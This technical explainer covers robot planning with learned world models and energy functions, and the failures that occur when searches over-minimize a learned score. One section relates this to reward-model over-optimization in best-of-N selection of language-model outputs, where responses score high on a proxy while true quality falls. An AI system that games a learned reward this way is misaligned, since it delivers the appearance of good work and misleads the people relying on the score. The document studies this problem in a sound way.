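A robot can search for actions that reach a goal, much as the solvers inside attention layers search for a model that fits a text. It needs a world model, a network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. A planner can use this network to predict where a sequence of actions would lead, score the result, and adjust the actions before the robot moves. The score is an energy that takes the current situation and the goal as input and the action sequence as the candidate answer.

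### An energy over action sequences

Most recent systems predict in a learned representation, or latent space. An encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers $z$, and a predictor $f$ computes the next list from the current one and an action:

$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = f(\hat{z}_t, a_t)$$

Researchers call models that learn to predict representations instead of pixels joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). The user gives the goal as an image, which the encoder turns into $z_g$. A plan of $H$ actions that starts from the current state $z_1$ then has the energy

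$$E(a_1, \dots, a_H) = \|\hat{z}_{H+1} - z_g\|^2$$

The system searches for the plan with the lowest energy and carries out the plan's first action or first few actions. Then it takes a new image and plans again. Engineers call this loop model-predictive control. Prediction errors add up along a plan, but each new image replaces a predicted state with the real one.

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the encoder from DINOv2, an existing image network that represents an image as 196 patches of 384 numbers each. They kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained only the predictor, which has about 19 million parameters, on recorded images and actions. The last part of the energy, the squared distance, is a fixed formula. The energy is still learned because the formula measures distance in a learned representation, and the trained predictor supplies one of the two points.

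Such a model is trained to predict the next representation, so training never runs a search, as unrolled training does, or compares good plans with bad ones, as contrastive training does. Plans that work therefore get low energy only to the extent that the model's predictions are accurate. But the same world model can serve any goal that the user can show it. Dai and Du describe this flexibility as adding energies. A planner can combine a learned energy for plausible robot movements with separate energies for a destination and for obstacles.

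### Searching by sampling

The most common search is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which needs only energy values and no gradients. With the settings in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026), it works as follows:

1. Draw 300 action sequences from a normal distribution over plans.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and compute its energy.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest energy.
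4. Replace the mean and spread of the distribution with those of the 30, and draw again.

After 30 rounds, the distribution has narrowed around one plan, and the search has computed 9,000 predicted rollouts. Each rollout covers five blocks of five small movements. The predictor runs once per block, so it has run 45,000 times to produce a single plan.

Path-integral control, often abbreviated MPPI, keeps all the samples and weights them by energy. It adds noise to the current plan many times, gives each noisy version a weight proportional to $\exp(-E/\lambda)$, and takes the weighted average as the new plan. If three samples have energies 1, 2 and 5 and $\lambda$ is 1, their weights are 72%, 27% and 1%. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more of the weight on the best sample. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) uses this method as its default planner.

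Both methods average good plans, which can fail when there are two ways around an obstacle. If half of the best samples pass on the left and half on the right, their mean runs into the obstacle. The next round of sampling usually resolves this, because by chance more of the best samples pass on one side.

### Gradient descent through the rollout

Since the world model is a neural network, a planner can also compute how the energy changes with each action. It starts from a random plan, predicts the outcome, and backpropagates the energy through every use of the predictor to the actions. Then it moves all the actions slightly down the gradient and repeats. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 such steps.

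Including their backward passes, these 100 gradient steps take about as much computation as 200 rollouts, while CEM uses 9,000 rollouts, 45 times as much. The difference in running time is smaller because a chip can run the 300 samples of each CEM round in parallel. Agrawal and colleagues found that planning a single sequence on one A100 chip took from seconds to a couple of minutes with gradient descent, and from a few minutes to over half an hour with CEM, depending on the settings.

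Gradient descent gets stuck in local minima more easily than CEM. Suppose the goal is behind a wall and the door is off to one side. A plan that heads straight for the goal ends against the wall, and small changes to its actions leave the robot on the same side, so the gradient doesn't direct the plan toward the door. CEM can find the door if a few of its 300 samples happen to pass through it.

The advantage of gradients grows with the number of values in a plan, because one backward pass gives a direction for changing all of them. If a random draw gets each value roughly right half the time, it gets all ten values of a short plan right about once in 1,024 draws, and all 50 values of a longer plan about once in $10^{15}$. CEM needs fewer samples than this because it improves its distribution each round, but it still needs more as plans get longer. Agrawal and colleagues tested both searches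 on recordings of people moving, where each action has 48 numbers, so a plan of 16 actions has 768. On the longest plans, CEM ended further from the target pose than gradient descent did with the same world model. But CEM had only 1,280 rollouts per plan for this task, so the test doesn't show how it would do with the usual 9,000.

Long horizons are hard for both searches because the predictions get worse. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves an upper limit on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best one, and this limit grows in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible result, and the actual gap may be well below the limit. Gradient-based search has an additional problem on long plans because the signal for the first action passes through every later prediction. Over twenty predictions, a small change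 grows about 3,300 times if each prediction multiplies it by 1.5, and shrinks to about 1% of its size if each multiplies it by 0.8. Planners keep this chain of predictions short by predicting several movements at a time.

Some planners combine CEM with gradient descent. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) takes gradient steps on every sampled plan within each CEM round. *CEM-GD* (2021) uses CEM only to find a good starting plan, then refines it with ten gradient steps. In the 2023 video benchmark's experiments, this version succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 48% for L-BFGS, which uses only gradients.

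### DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC

Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM on six simulated tasks. In Maze, the planner steers a ball through a maze. In Wall, it must pass through a door into another room. In Push-T, it pushes a T-shaped block into a target position within 25 steps. The table shows the share of tasks it solved with each search method. A plan without correction is one the system carried out in full without looking again.

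| Search | Maze | Push-T | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no correction | 22% | 28% | – |
| CEM, no correction | 80% | 86% | 74% |
| CEM with replanning | 98% | 90% | 96% |

CEM clearly outperformed gradient descent. Replanning helped most in Maze and Wall, and only slightly on Push-T. Zhou and colleagues did not report results for gradient descent with replanning, but later work suggests that it would have done much better than 28%.

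Other world models did far worse on Push-T. DreamerV3 solved 30%. TD-MPC2, another baseline, solved none of the four tasks scored by success rate. But both models normally learn from rewards, which the experiment withheld. The comparison shows that DINO-WM can work without rewards, but it doesn't establish that DINO-WM is better when rewards are available.

The quality of the plans depended heavily on the training data. DINO-WM solved 8% of the Push-T tasks with 200 recorded trajectories, 48% with 1,000, and 92% with 18,500. On blocks of unfamiliar shapes, it solved 34%. Planning with a fairly small CEM search, with 100 samples and ten rounds, took 53 seconds. That is acceptable in a simulation but too slow for a robot that has to react to a moving object.

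*V-JEPA 2* (2025) brought the method to real robots. Its encoder first learned from over a million hours of internet video. A predictor that takes actions as input, V-JEPA 2-AC, then learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The survey *World Models* (2026) stresses that the system planned on physical robot arms without any reward or training for the specific task. It could grasp and move objects, but people supplied the intermediate goals. For example, before the robot could pick up a cup and put it elsewhere, someone had to divide the task into stages short enough for the planner.

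Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, studied which design choices make such systems work. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), they found that the key is a predictor that takes actions as input and predicts representations instead of pixels. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues also suggests that predicting representations works better, since success on Push-T fell from 92% to 80% when they also trained DINO-WM's predictor to help reconstruct the image.

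### Plans that exploit errors in the world model

Gradient descent often finds plans that have low predicted energy but fail in the environment. Suppose a cart starts at position 0 and moves by its action $a$, but its motor can't move it by more than 1. The recordings contain only actions up to 1, so the world model has learned that the cart always moves by $a$. The goal is at position 3, and the predicted energy is $(a - 3)^2$. Starting from $a = 0.5$, gradient descent raises the action to 3, and the predicted energy falls from 6.25 to 0. But the real cart stops at 1, so the true squared distance to the goal falls only to 4 and stays there as the action rises past 1.

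Limiting the size of the actions would fix this example. In a real planner, the errors also depend on unusual combinations of states and actions, even when each state and action is within its normal range, so a simple limit cannot remove them.

Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap between the true and the predicted energy on 50 maze tasks. With gradient descent, the gap kept growing because the predicted energy fell while the true energy hardly improved. With CEM there was almost no gap, probably because CEM returns the average of 30 good plans, and a prediction error that affects only a narrow range of actions would make few of those plans look good.

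They tried two ways to repair the world model. Online world modeling finds a plan by gradient descent, carries it out in a simulator, and trains the predictor on what happened. This resembles the replay buffer in IREM. Adversarial world modeling needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it finds the small change to the state and action that most increases the prediction error, then trains the predictor to predict correctly despite the change. This smooths the energy, so gradient descent encounters fewer poor local minima.

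The table shows the share of 50 tasks solved, with replanning in every case. Reacher is a task with a two-joint robot arm.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online training | Gradient, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

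After adversarial training, gradient descent matched or beat CEM on all four tasks in about a tenth of the time. Agrawal and colleagues also report that it tied CEM on a task with a rope and did slightly worse on one with loose particles. These results make gradient descent a practical choice, but they don't establish that it finds better plans than CEM. CEM ran only on the original model, and adversarial training might have improved its results too. In Maze, gradient descent solved only three more tasks out of 50. On Wall, Zhou and colleagues had reported 96% for CEM with the same kind of model, which equals the best gradient descent result.

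Agrawal and colleagues conclude from the weak results of online training that more data and compute alone will not make gradient planning viable. Their experiment is too limited to show this, because they fine-tuned each model for only one pass over at most 6,000 new rollouts, and in Maze even that raised success by 20 points. On Push-T, however, the extra data barely changed the success rate or the shape of the energy, while smoothing improved both. The gap therefore seems to come at least partly from the shape of the energy between the recorded points.

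Sampling can have the same problem. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) warns that a broad search can select exactly the candidates where the learned objective extrapolates. *Mind the Gap* (2026) observed this when CEM searched over high-level actions, and addressed it by keeping the search close to the training data.

### Ranking plans instead of optimizing them

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined the gap more closely by carrying out many plans from the same simulator state. Their world models come from *H-JEPA* (2026), which plans on two or three time scales. The top level chooses a distant subgoal in the latent space, the level below treats it as its goal, and the lowest level controls the robot. Each level minimizes its energy with up to 90 gradient steps.

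In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze, the true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten gradient steps and to 22.8 after 30, then rose to 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, and after 90 steps it was 16.7 lower than the true error, about twice the earlier difference. The cart example shows the same pattern, since the cart's real position improves only while the action is within the range of the recordings.

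Liu and colleagues explain it by writing the predicted cost as the true cost minus an error $\epsilon(a)$, which they call optimism. The direction of a gradient step is then

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a) + \nabla \epsilon(a)$$

so each step both improves the plan and looks for actions about which the model is too optimistic. Once the plan is nearly as good as it can get, most of the remaining gain comes from the second term.

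Choosing among finished plans requires less of the model. If it overestimates every plan by the same amount, their order doesn't change. Liu and colleagues took eight plans from each of three sources at 300 states and compared the model's ranking with the actual outcomes. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and random choice would pick the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | Correlation | Best plan picked | True error of the picked plan | Average optimism |
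|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recordings from similar states | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Network that proposes plans for the goal | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model ranked optimized plans no better than chance, perhaps partly because these plans were about equally good. In the cart example, actions of 2.8, 2.9 and 3 all leave the cart at position 1, so none is better than the others. But the high optimism shows that the predictions were also wrong. On the other sources, the model ranked plans better than chance but still missed the best one almost four times out of five.

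In AntMaze, H-JEPA starts 100 searches at the lowest level and keeps the plan with the lowest energy. Liu and colleagues increased the number of searches to 500, but the average success rate stayed at about 70%. Three runs with different random starts solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the same 50 tasks, and 92% of the tasks were solved in at least one run. Good plans were therefore within reach for more tasks than any single run solved, but choosing the plan with the lowest energy did not identify them.

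CriticJEPA therefore uses a separate network for most of the search. This network is trained on recordings to produce the actions that took the robot from one state to a later one. At test time, it proposes many plans for reaching the current goal, and CriticJEPA uses the world model to select the one with the lowest energy. A longer version first improves each proposal with five gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original. The table gives averages over three world models in AntMaze, with computation in trillions of operations per task.

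| Planner | Solved | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 67.6% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no selection | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| Selection among 100 to 200 proposals per level | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Five gradient steps on 25 to 100 proposals, then selection | 89.1% | 5.11 |

The count leaves out the training of the proposal network, which the plain gradient search doesn't need, but a 26-fold reduction with more tasks solved is still a strong result. A test with a single world model also supports using short searches, since success was 84.0% with no gradient steps, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty.

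The results on the other tasks provide weaker evidence about the world model. When a robot arm had to move a cube, one proposal without any selection solved every task, while gradient search solved about half. Comparing plans therefore could not improve success, and five gradient steps on a smaller set of proposals lowered it to 92.0% in one of the two versions. The proposal network had in effect learned the task from recordings. On the two-level version of Push-T, however, selection and refinement raised success from 34.7% for one proposal to 57.3%, compared with 43.3% for gradient search. Liu and colleagues did not test CEM on these models, so sampling without a proposal network might also have avoided the worst errors.

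### What the distance between representations measures

A planner can also fail with perfect predictions if a small distance to the goal representation doesn't mean that the task is done. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder gives every image the same representation, so every plan has the same energy. This can happen when the encoder and predictor train together, because it brings the prediction error to zero. Other energy-based models prevent collapse with contrastive training, and DINO-WM avoids it with a fixed encoder. LeWorldModel, a 2026 system that trains the encoder and predictor together, adds a loss that keeps the representations spread out.

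Representations that have not collapsed can still lack information the task requires. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that leave out physical information needed for planning. For example, if an encoder ignored the block's angle in Push-T, a plan that left the block in the right place but at the wrong angle would have an energy of zero. Also training the encoder to predict physical quantities improved both prediction and planning.

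The squared distance can also have the opposite fault and include differences that don't matter to the task. It adds up every difference between two representations, whether in an object's position or the scene's appearance. In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, a plain JEPA solved 72.2% of Push-T tasks when all scenes had the same appearance, but only 9.1% when there were 24 different appearances. With the paper's proposed training method, the success rates were 87.5% and 77.2%.

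Zhou and colleagues found a similarly large effect when they changed only the encoder. DINO-WM's success rate on Push-T fell from 90% to 44% when the encoder produced one summary vector per image instead of one vector per patch. A summary vector may encode that a block is on a table but not exactly where. In the maze, where the planner tracks only one ball, both encoders did almost equally well.

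Several groups change the cost or the representation rather than the search. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, reshape the latent space so that distances better reflect progress on the task, and report more successful plans than LeWorldModel with several kinds of search. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) keeps the encoder and predictor fixed and learns the cost itself. The ordinary squared distance in that system gives equal weight to 327,680 numbers per image, most of which probably have little to do with any particular goal. A learned cost can give more weight to the relevant ones, but it also adds another learned function whose errors the search can exploit.

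*AdaJEPA* instead corrects the predictor while the robot is working. After each block of actions, it compares the predicted state with the real one and takes a gradient step on the weights before planning again. Its weights therefore change at test time, as in test-time training layers. One gradient step per replanning was enough to improve success substantially.

### LeCun's 2022 architecture

In 2022, LeCun made this planning loop the center of a design for general intelligence, in a paper called *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) summarizes the loop: a world model predicts the results of candidate actions, a cost module evaluates each predicted future, and the planner carries out only the first step of the cheapest plan before it plans again. The cost of a state $s$ has two parts:

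$$C(s) = \text{IC}(s) + \text{TC}(s)$$

The intrinsic cost IC is a function that learning can't change. It plays the role of pain or hunger and is high in states that the designers want the agent to avoid. The trainable critic TC estimates future intrinsic cost. It learns from a memory of earlier states and the costs that followed.

The critic lets the agent account for events beyond its planning horizon. Suppose a robot plans ten seconds ahead and its battery will last another minute. No plan leads to an empty battery within ten seconds, so the intrinsic cost is the same whether the robot moves toward the charger or away from it. A critic that has learned that the battery tends to run out far from the charger will raise the cost of moving away.

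None of the experiments above tests this part of the design, because DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and H-JEPA all plan toward a supplied goal image and have neither an intrinsic cost nor a critic that estimates it. The results on exploited errors suggest that the design could have trouble even if the intrinsic cost is fixed and correct, since the planner applies that cost to predicted states and adds the output of a learned critic. A search can lower the total by finding plans for which the predicted states are too favorable or the critic's cost estimates are too low. LeCun also presents the fixed cost as a way to keep such agents safe, which some AI safety researchers dispute. He now pursues world models as executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company that, according to Observer, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026.

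### Policies that minimize an energy without a world model

A robot can also minimize an energy over actions without predicting their results. Implicit Behavioral Cloning, which Pete Florence and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses demonstrations to learn an energy $E(o, a)$ for an observation $o$ and an action $a$, then carries out the action with the lowest energy. As in the square-root example, the energy can have more than one minimum. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, it can have a minimum on each side, while a policy trained on squared error averages the two and steers into the obstacle.

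Training is contrastive. For each demonstrated action $a$, the method draws random alternatives $a'_1, \dots, a'_n$ and uses the loss

$$-\log \frac{e^{-E(o, a)}}{e^{-E(o, a)} + \sum_j e^{-E(o, a'_j)}}$$

which is low when the demonstrated action has a much lower energy than all the alternatives. If its energy is 0 and three alternatives have an energy of 2, the loss is 0.34.

Random alternatives are usually obviously bad. If each number in an action lies between −1 and 1, a random action falls within 0.1 of the demonstrated one in every dimension about 1% of the time with two dimensions, but only once in ten million draws with seven. Training then rarely corrects the energy close to the right action, where the search makes its final choice. Florence and colleagues added gradient penalties, and Agrawal and colleagues note that these make the energy smoother and the optimization more stable.

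Cheng Chi and colleagues, who introduced Diffusion Policy in 2023, still found that Implicit Behavioral Cloning was unstable to train and that its success rate varied so much between checkpoints that it was hard to choose one. They attributed this to its need for examples of wrong actions. Diffusion Policy doesn't need such examples because it is a diffusion model, and it became a standard choice in robotics.

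EBT-Policy (2025) returns to an explicit energy but trains it like an Energy-Based Transformer, so it too needs no examples of wrong actions. It reportedly outperformed diffusion-based policies in simulation and on real robots. Two refinement steps are enough on only some tasks.

Such a policy assigns low energy to actions that resemble what the demonstrators did in a similar situation, whereas a planner assigns low energy to actions whose predicted outcome resembles the goal image. The planner can therefore take on a new goal without new demonstrations, but it can also choose actions that no demonstrator would have taken, and its world model's predictions are most likely to be wrong for those actions.

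## What happens when the energy is minimized further than in training

A planner that searches a learned world model for too long finds plans that only look better. Any learned energy can have this problem, because training shapes it only at the candidates that the training searches or examples reach. More steps or more candidates can take a search outside that region. Low energy and a correct answer can then come apart in four ways:

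- The search takes more steps than in training and goes past the correct answer.
- The search settles at a spurious minimum.
- The search reaches candidates unlike any in training, where the energy is too low by mistake.
- The steps are too large, so the candidate moves away from a correct answer that does have the lowest energy.

### A second step after training with one

Suppose training uses a single refinement step, always from $y = 0$, and the network has learned to compute the right answer $y^*$ from the input. Then the following energy has zero training loss:

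$$E(x, y) = -\frac{y \cdot y^*}{\alpha}$$

A model can learn the energy $-y^*y/\alpha$, where $y$ is the candidate, $y^*$ is the right answer and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient is $-y^*/\alpha$ everywhere, so the first step moves the candidate from 0 to exactly $y^*$, the second to $2y^*$ and the third to $3y^*$. If the right answer is 3 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the energy is $-6y$. It falls from 0 at the start to −18 at the right answer and −36 after the second step, and it has no minimum. This model is in effect an ordinary one-pass network, because its gradient already contains the answer.

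Random starts rule this energy out. From a start $y_0$, the step would end at $y_0 + y^*$, which is wrong by $y_0$. For one step to reach $y^*$ from every start, the gradient must be

$$\nabla_y E(x, y_0) = \frac{y_0 - y^*}{\alpha}$$

and the only energy with this gradient, apart from an added constant, is $\|y - y^*\|^2 / 2\alpha$. Its minimum is at the right answer, so a second step changes nothing.

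Real training gives less assurance that further steps will stay at the right answer, because the starting points cover only part of the space. If they all lie between −1 and 1 and the right answer is 3, the loss determines the gradient between −1 and 1 but not at 3, where a second step would begin. A replay buffer or a random number of steps helps by pushing the gradient at the right answer toward zero. EBTs trained without a random number of steps gained nothing from longer searches.

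The energy can have zero gradient at the right answer without having a minimum there. The answer could be at a maximum, where the smallest disturbance would send the candidate away. Noise in training helps because it puts candidates near the answer, and the loss then favors an energy that brings them back.

### Correct answers that further steps overwrite

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a looped model without an energy, but it shows the same failure. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tested a version trained on very hard Sudokus. Once it had solved one of these, further rounds of updates did not change the answer. But on puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. In one case it had the right board after each of the first two rounds and then replaced it with wrong ones. It sometimes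 failed in every round on a puzzle with a single empty cell, which is possible because the network rewrites the whole board, including the given digits.

Ren and Liu trace the problem to the training data. All the training puzzles were hard, and each round was trained separately to solve them, so the model got little practice with nearly finished boards. They added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in. This eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. An energy-based model would still have needed such practice, since minimizing the linear energy above also changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

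### Wrong answers where the search settles

HRM can also settle on a wrong board. Ren and Liu found puzzles on which its internal state stopped changing while the error remained high. On others, it stayed near such a state for many rounds before jumping to the solution. For one puzzle, they tried starting points around a correct and an incorrect resting point. The model reached the solution in one or two rounds when it started closer to the correct point, but otherwise stayed at the incorrect one for many rounds or permanently.

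*Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls such stable wrong states spurious fixed points. It argues that extra computation is useful only if the updates correct errors instead of stabilizing them.

To find out why the model stayed in the wrong state, Ren and Liu counted conflicts on the board by adding up each digit's repeats in every row, column and box. Three 5s in one row add 2 to the count. Between the wrong resting point and the right one, the count rose slightly before it dropped to zero, so the wrong board was at a shallow local minimum. They caution that it would be premature to say HRM minimizes this count. The count also cannot be the whole objective, because it is zero for every legal board, including those that contradict the given digits.

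More recent models still stop at wrong answers, though rarely. When Hoover and colleagues tested CRAM against looped models on Sudoku, five models, including HRM and the EBR, had a wrong board in 0.05% to 3.54% of the puzzles where their stopping rules halted them.

More training data seems to reduce the number of spurious minima. Pham trained a small diffusion model on points from a circle. With two points, the model learned a separate minimum at each. With nine, it also had minima where there was no training point, and with 1,000, the low-energy region became a continuous ring. In image generators, the share of spurious patterns also rose and then fell as the training set grew, and larger models needed more data before it fell. These patterns differ somewhat from wrong puzzle answers, because a new image is not necessarily a mistake. But CRAM also settled on many incorrect boards when it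 had few training puzzles.

### Comparing more candidates

The wrong board in Ren and Liu's example had more conflicts than the right one, so if several searches had ended at different boards, choosing the one with the fewest conflicts would have helped. A false minimum deeper than the true one is more dangerous, because choosing the result with the lowest energy would select it.

Suppose each search has a 1% chance of ending in such a minimum. The chance that at least one of $N$ searches does so is

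$$1 - 0.99^N$$

which is 10% for 10 candidates and 63% for 100. Past some number of candidates, adding more therefore makes selection worse. Taking the most common answer can be safer. If each search also has a 20% chance of finding the right answer, about 20 of the 100 candidates would be right and only one would be in a deep false minimum. But a vote fails if one particular wrong answer is more common than the right one.

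Hoover and colleagues' results for the EBR may include a case of this. On graphs with eight nodes, a single search per graph left no conflicting edges in any of three training runs, but choosing the lowest-energy answer out of 20 left an average of 2.7 conflicts per run across the test graphs. The reported spread is consistent with eight conflicts in one run and none in the other two. The errors are few, and the same kind of selection raised accuracy on 10×10 queens boards from 99.31% to 99.99%. Still, the coloring result shows more candidates can hurt even a very accurate model.

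Gladstone and colleagues claim that EBTs become more robust to their own errors with training, because the harm from choosing among ten candidates instead of two faded during training. This is evidence of improvement, but ten candidates are too few to show that the problem is gone. In the example above, a set of ten candidates would include a false minimum only 10% of the time, and averaging over many tokens could hide the damage. If training lowered the risk per candidate from 1% to 0.01%, a set of 100 candidates would include a false minimum 1% of the time, but a set of 10,000 would include one 63% of the time.

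### Over-optimization of learned scores

Choosing the lowest-energy candidate is the same operation as best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a language model generates $N$ responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A reward model is a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Dai and Du treat this kind of selection as one way to minimize an energy equal to the negative reward. Research on reward models therefore also provides evidence about learned energies.

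Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate its judgments. As they optimized responses against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-$N$ sampling, the gain in the large model's score closely followed

$$d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $d$ measures how far selection has moved the responses away from what the language model normally writes. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the decline. The experiment could measure the decline precisely because the large model stood in for the truth, but that model is itself only an approximation of human judgment.

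The distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-$N$ sampling is about $\log N - (N-1)/N$. It grows slowly with $N$, from 1.9 for 100 candidates to 2.4 for 1,000. One reason is that best-of-$N$ sampling can only choose among responses that the language model already generates. Gradient descent on a candidate can instead construct answers that no model would have generated, like the plans that exploited the world model in Liu and colleagues' robot maze.

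In 2025, Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues proved that best-of-$N$ sampling with an imperfect reward model can get worse when $N$ is large. They also proposed a more cautious rule that chooses at random among responses scoring above a threshold. Responses further above the threshold are more likely to be chosen, but even an exceptionally high score does not guarantee selection. Under their assumptions, the guarantee for this rule does not weaken as the number of candidates grows.

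The same problem arises in offline design, where engineers look for a better design using only existing measurements. For example, they might train a network to predict the brightness of proteins from measured sequences, then follow its gradient to a new sequence. Such a search often ends at a design whose predicted score is high but whose real score is not. In 2021, Brandon Trabucco and colleagues proposed conservative objective models to address this. Their method runs the search from known designs during training, lowers the predicted score where the search ends, and raises it at the known designs. If the predicted score is treated as negative energy, this is contrastive training in which the search supplies the wrong answers.

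High energy could in principle indicate that an input is unfamiliar. Gladstone and colleagues found that a random text from outside the EBT's training data had higher energy than a text that was probably in it. They take this as a sign that EBTs "know what they don't know". However, the comparison doesn't cover candidates that a search has selected for their low energy. Even if most unfamiliar candidates have high energy, minimizing the energy will favor the exceptions.

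### Steps that overshoot

On a quadratic energy, each gradient descent step multiplies the error by $1 - \alpha k$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $k$ the curvature. If $\alpha k$ is 2.1 in some direction, the error there grows by 10% per step and changes sign each time. A short search during training may not reveal this, because an error that starts at 0.001 is still only 0.0013 after three steps and hardly affects the loss. After 100 steps it is about 14.

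This failure is easier to detect than the others because the energy eventually rises. IRED prevents it by rejecting any step that would increase the energy. Smaller steps also help, but they slow the search. Neither helps with a spurious minimum, where the energy is low and the candidate has stopped moving.

A rising energy doesn't always mean failure. Dehmamy and colleagues suggest that NRGPT may learn other ways to explore when its steps don't have to lower the energy. In their 30-step runs on ListOps, every final energy was below the initial one, although the energies of single tokens sometimes rose during the run. Noisy searches such as CRAM's also accept some increases.

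### What each remedy fixes and costs

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, step counts and step sizes in training | Going past the answer; dependence on one step size | Longer or less stable training |
| Wrong answers in training | Spurious minima near those wrong answers | Finding the wrong answers that matter |
| Noise in the search | Shallow minima; regions that training rarely visits | Disturbs good candidates too |
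| Conservative training | Energy too low on unfamiliar candidates | An extra search in training; may reject good new answers |
| Penalty for leaving the data | Unfamiliar candidates | Needs a model of the data and a well-chosen weight |
| Restarts with selection | Searches stuck above the lowest energy | More computation; more chances to meet a deep false minimum |
| Early stopping | Damage from late steps | Gives up improvements on hard problems |
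| Smaller steps, or rejecting steps that raise the energy | Overshooting | More steps; less ability to leave a local minimum |

The loss affects how well wrong answers work as training examples. *ZeroPoint* (2026) explains that likelihood training raises the energy of each wrong answer in proportion to its probability, while the hinge loss raises the energy of only the lowest-energy wrong answer. In a large space, neither loss can raise a deep minimum that no search or sample reaches during training.

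The search's objective can include a penalty for candidates that are rare in the data. If $p_0(y)$ models how common each candidate is, the search can minimize $E(x, y) - \log p_0(y)$ instead of $E(x, y)$ alone. Dai and Du call the corresponding probability model a residual energy-based model. A candidate that is 1,000 times rarer than another under $p_0$ must then have an energy at least 6.9 lower to be preferred. The model $p_0$ is usually learned too, so the search may also exploit its mistakes.

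The linear energy shows why the weight of such a penalty matters. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|y\|^2$, which penalizes distance from zero, creates a minimum at $y^*/(\alpha\lambda)$. This minimum is at the right answer, $y^*$, when $\lambda = 1/\alpha$, at $2y^*$ when $\lambda$ is half that, and at $y^*/2$ when $\lambda$ is twice that. A penalty that is too weak still lets the search go past the right answer, while one that is too strong keeps it from reaching correct answers that are unusual. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original language model had about the same effect as stopping earlier.

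Restarts helped HRM considerably, although it has no energy for choosing among the results. Random noise in its internal state usually disrupted the computation, so Ren and Liu varied the puzzle and the network. Relabeling the digits to make nine equivalent copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Running ten versions of the network saved at different points in training instead raised it to 64.2%. With both methods and the easier training puzzles, accuracy reached 96.9%. This takes about 100 runs per puzzle if every saved version solves every copy.

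*Energy-Based Reasoners* reports that choosing the lowest-energy result of five searches raised the EBR's accuracy on Maze-Hard only from 87.4% to 88.3%. This may be partly because another path as long as the reference solution counts as wrong but need not have a higher energy.

Early stopping needs a signal other than falling energy, since in the first example the energy never stops falling. Developers can use held-out problems to choose a fixed number of steps, but then hard problems get no more steps than easy ones, which removes a main advantage of these models. The EBR's gradient rule lets the number of steps vary by problem, but it depends on the convergence loss. CRAM's energy threshold also lets the number vary, but it works only if correct answers to different inputs have similar energies.

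### What a guarantee would require

A simple bound shows when minimizing a learned energy is safe. Let $E^*$ be an ideal energy that is 0 for the correct answer $y^*$ and at least 1 for every wrong one, for example the number of broken rules. Suppose the learned energy $E$ differs from $E^*$ by at most $\epsilon$ at every candidate. If $\hat{y}$ has the lowest learned energy, then

$$E^*(\hat{y}) \le E(\hat{y}) + \epsilon \le E(y^*) + \epsilon \le E^*(y^*) + 2\epsilon = 2\epsilon$$

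If $\epsilon$ is below 0.5, $\hat{y}$ must be correct, provided the limit on the error holds at every candidate the search could return. A Sudoku with 55 empty cells has about $3 \times 10^{52}$ candidates. Tests measure the error only on a sample, and a search for low energy favors candidates whose learned energy is too low.

A person can check CRAM's Sudoku energy by reading the weights, without testing every board. The 810 learned pairs match the rules, so a board with almost zero energy must be correct. Reading the maze weights shows that they describe dead-end pruning, which is known to solve every maze without loops. CRAM's general theorem is weaker, because it guarantees only that the energy never rises during smooth descent without noise, which is equally true when the weights are wrong.

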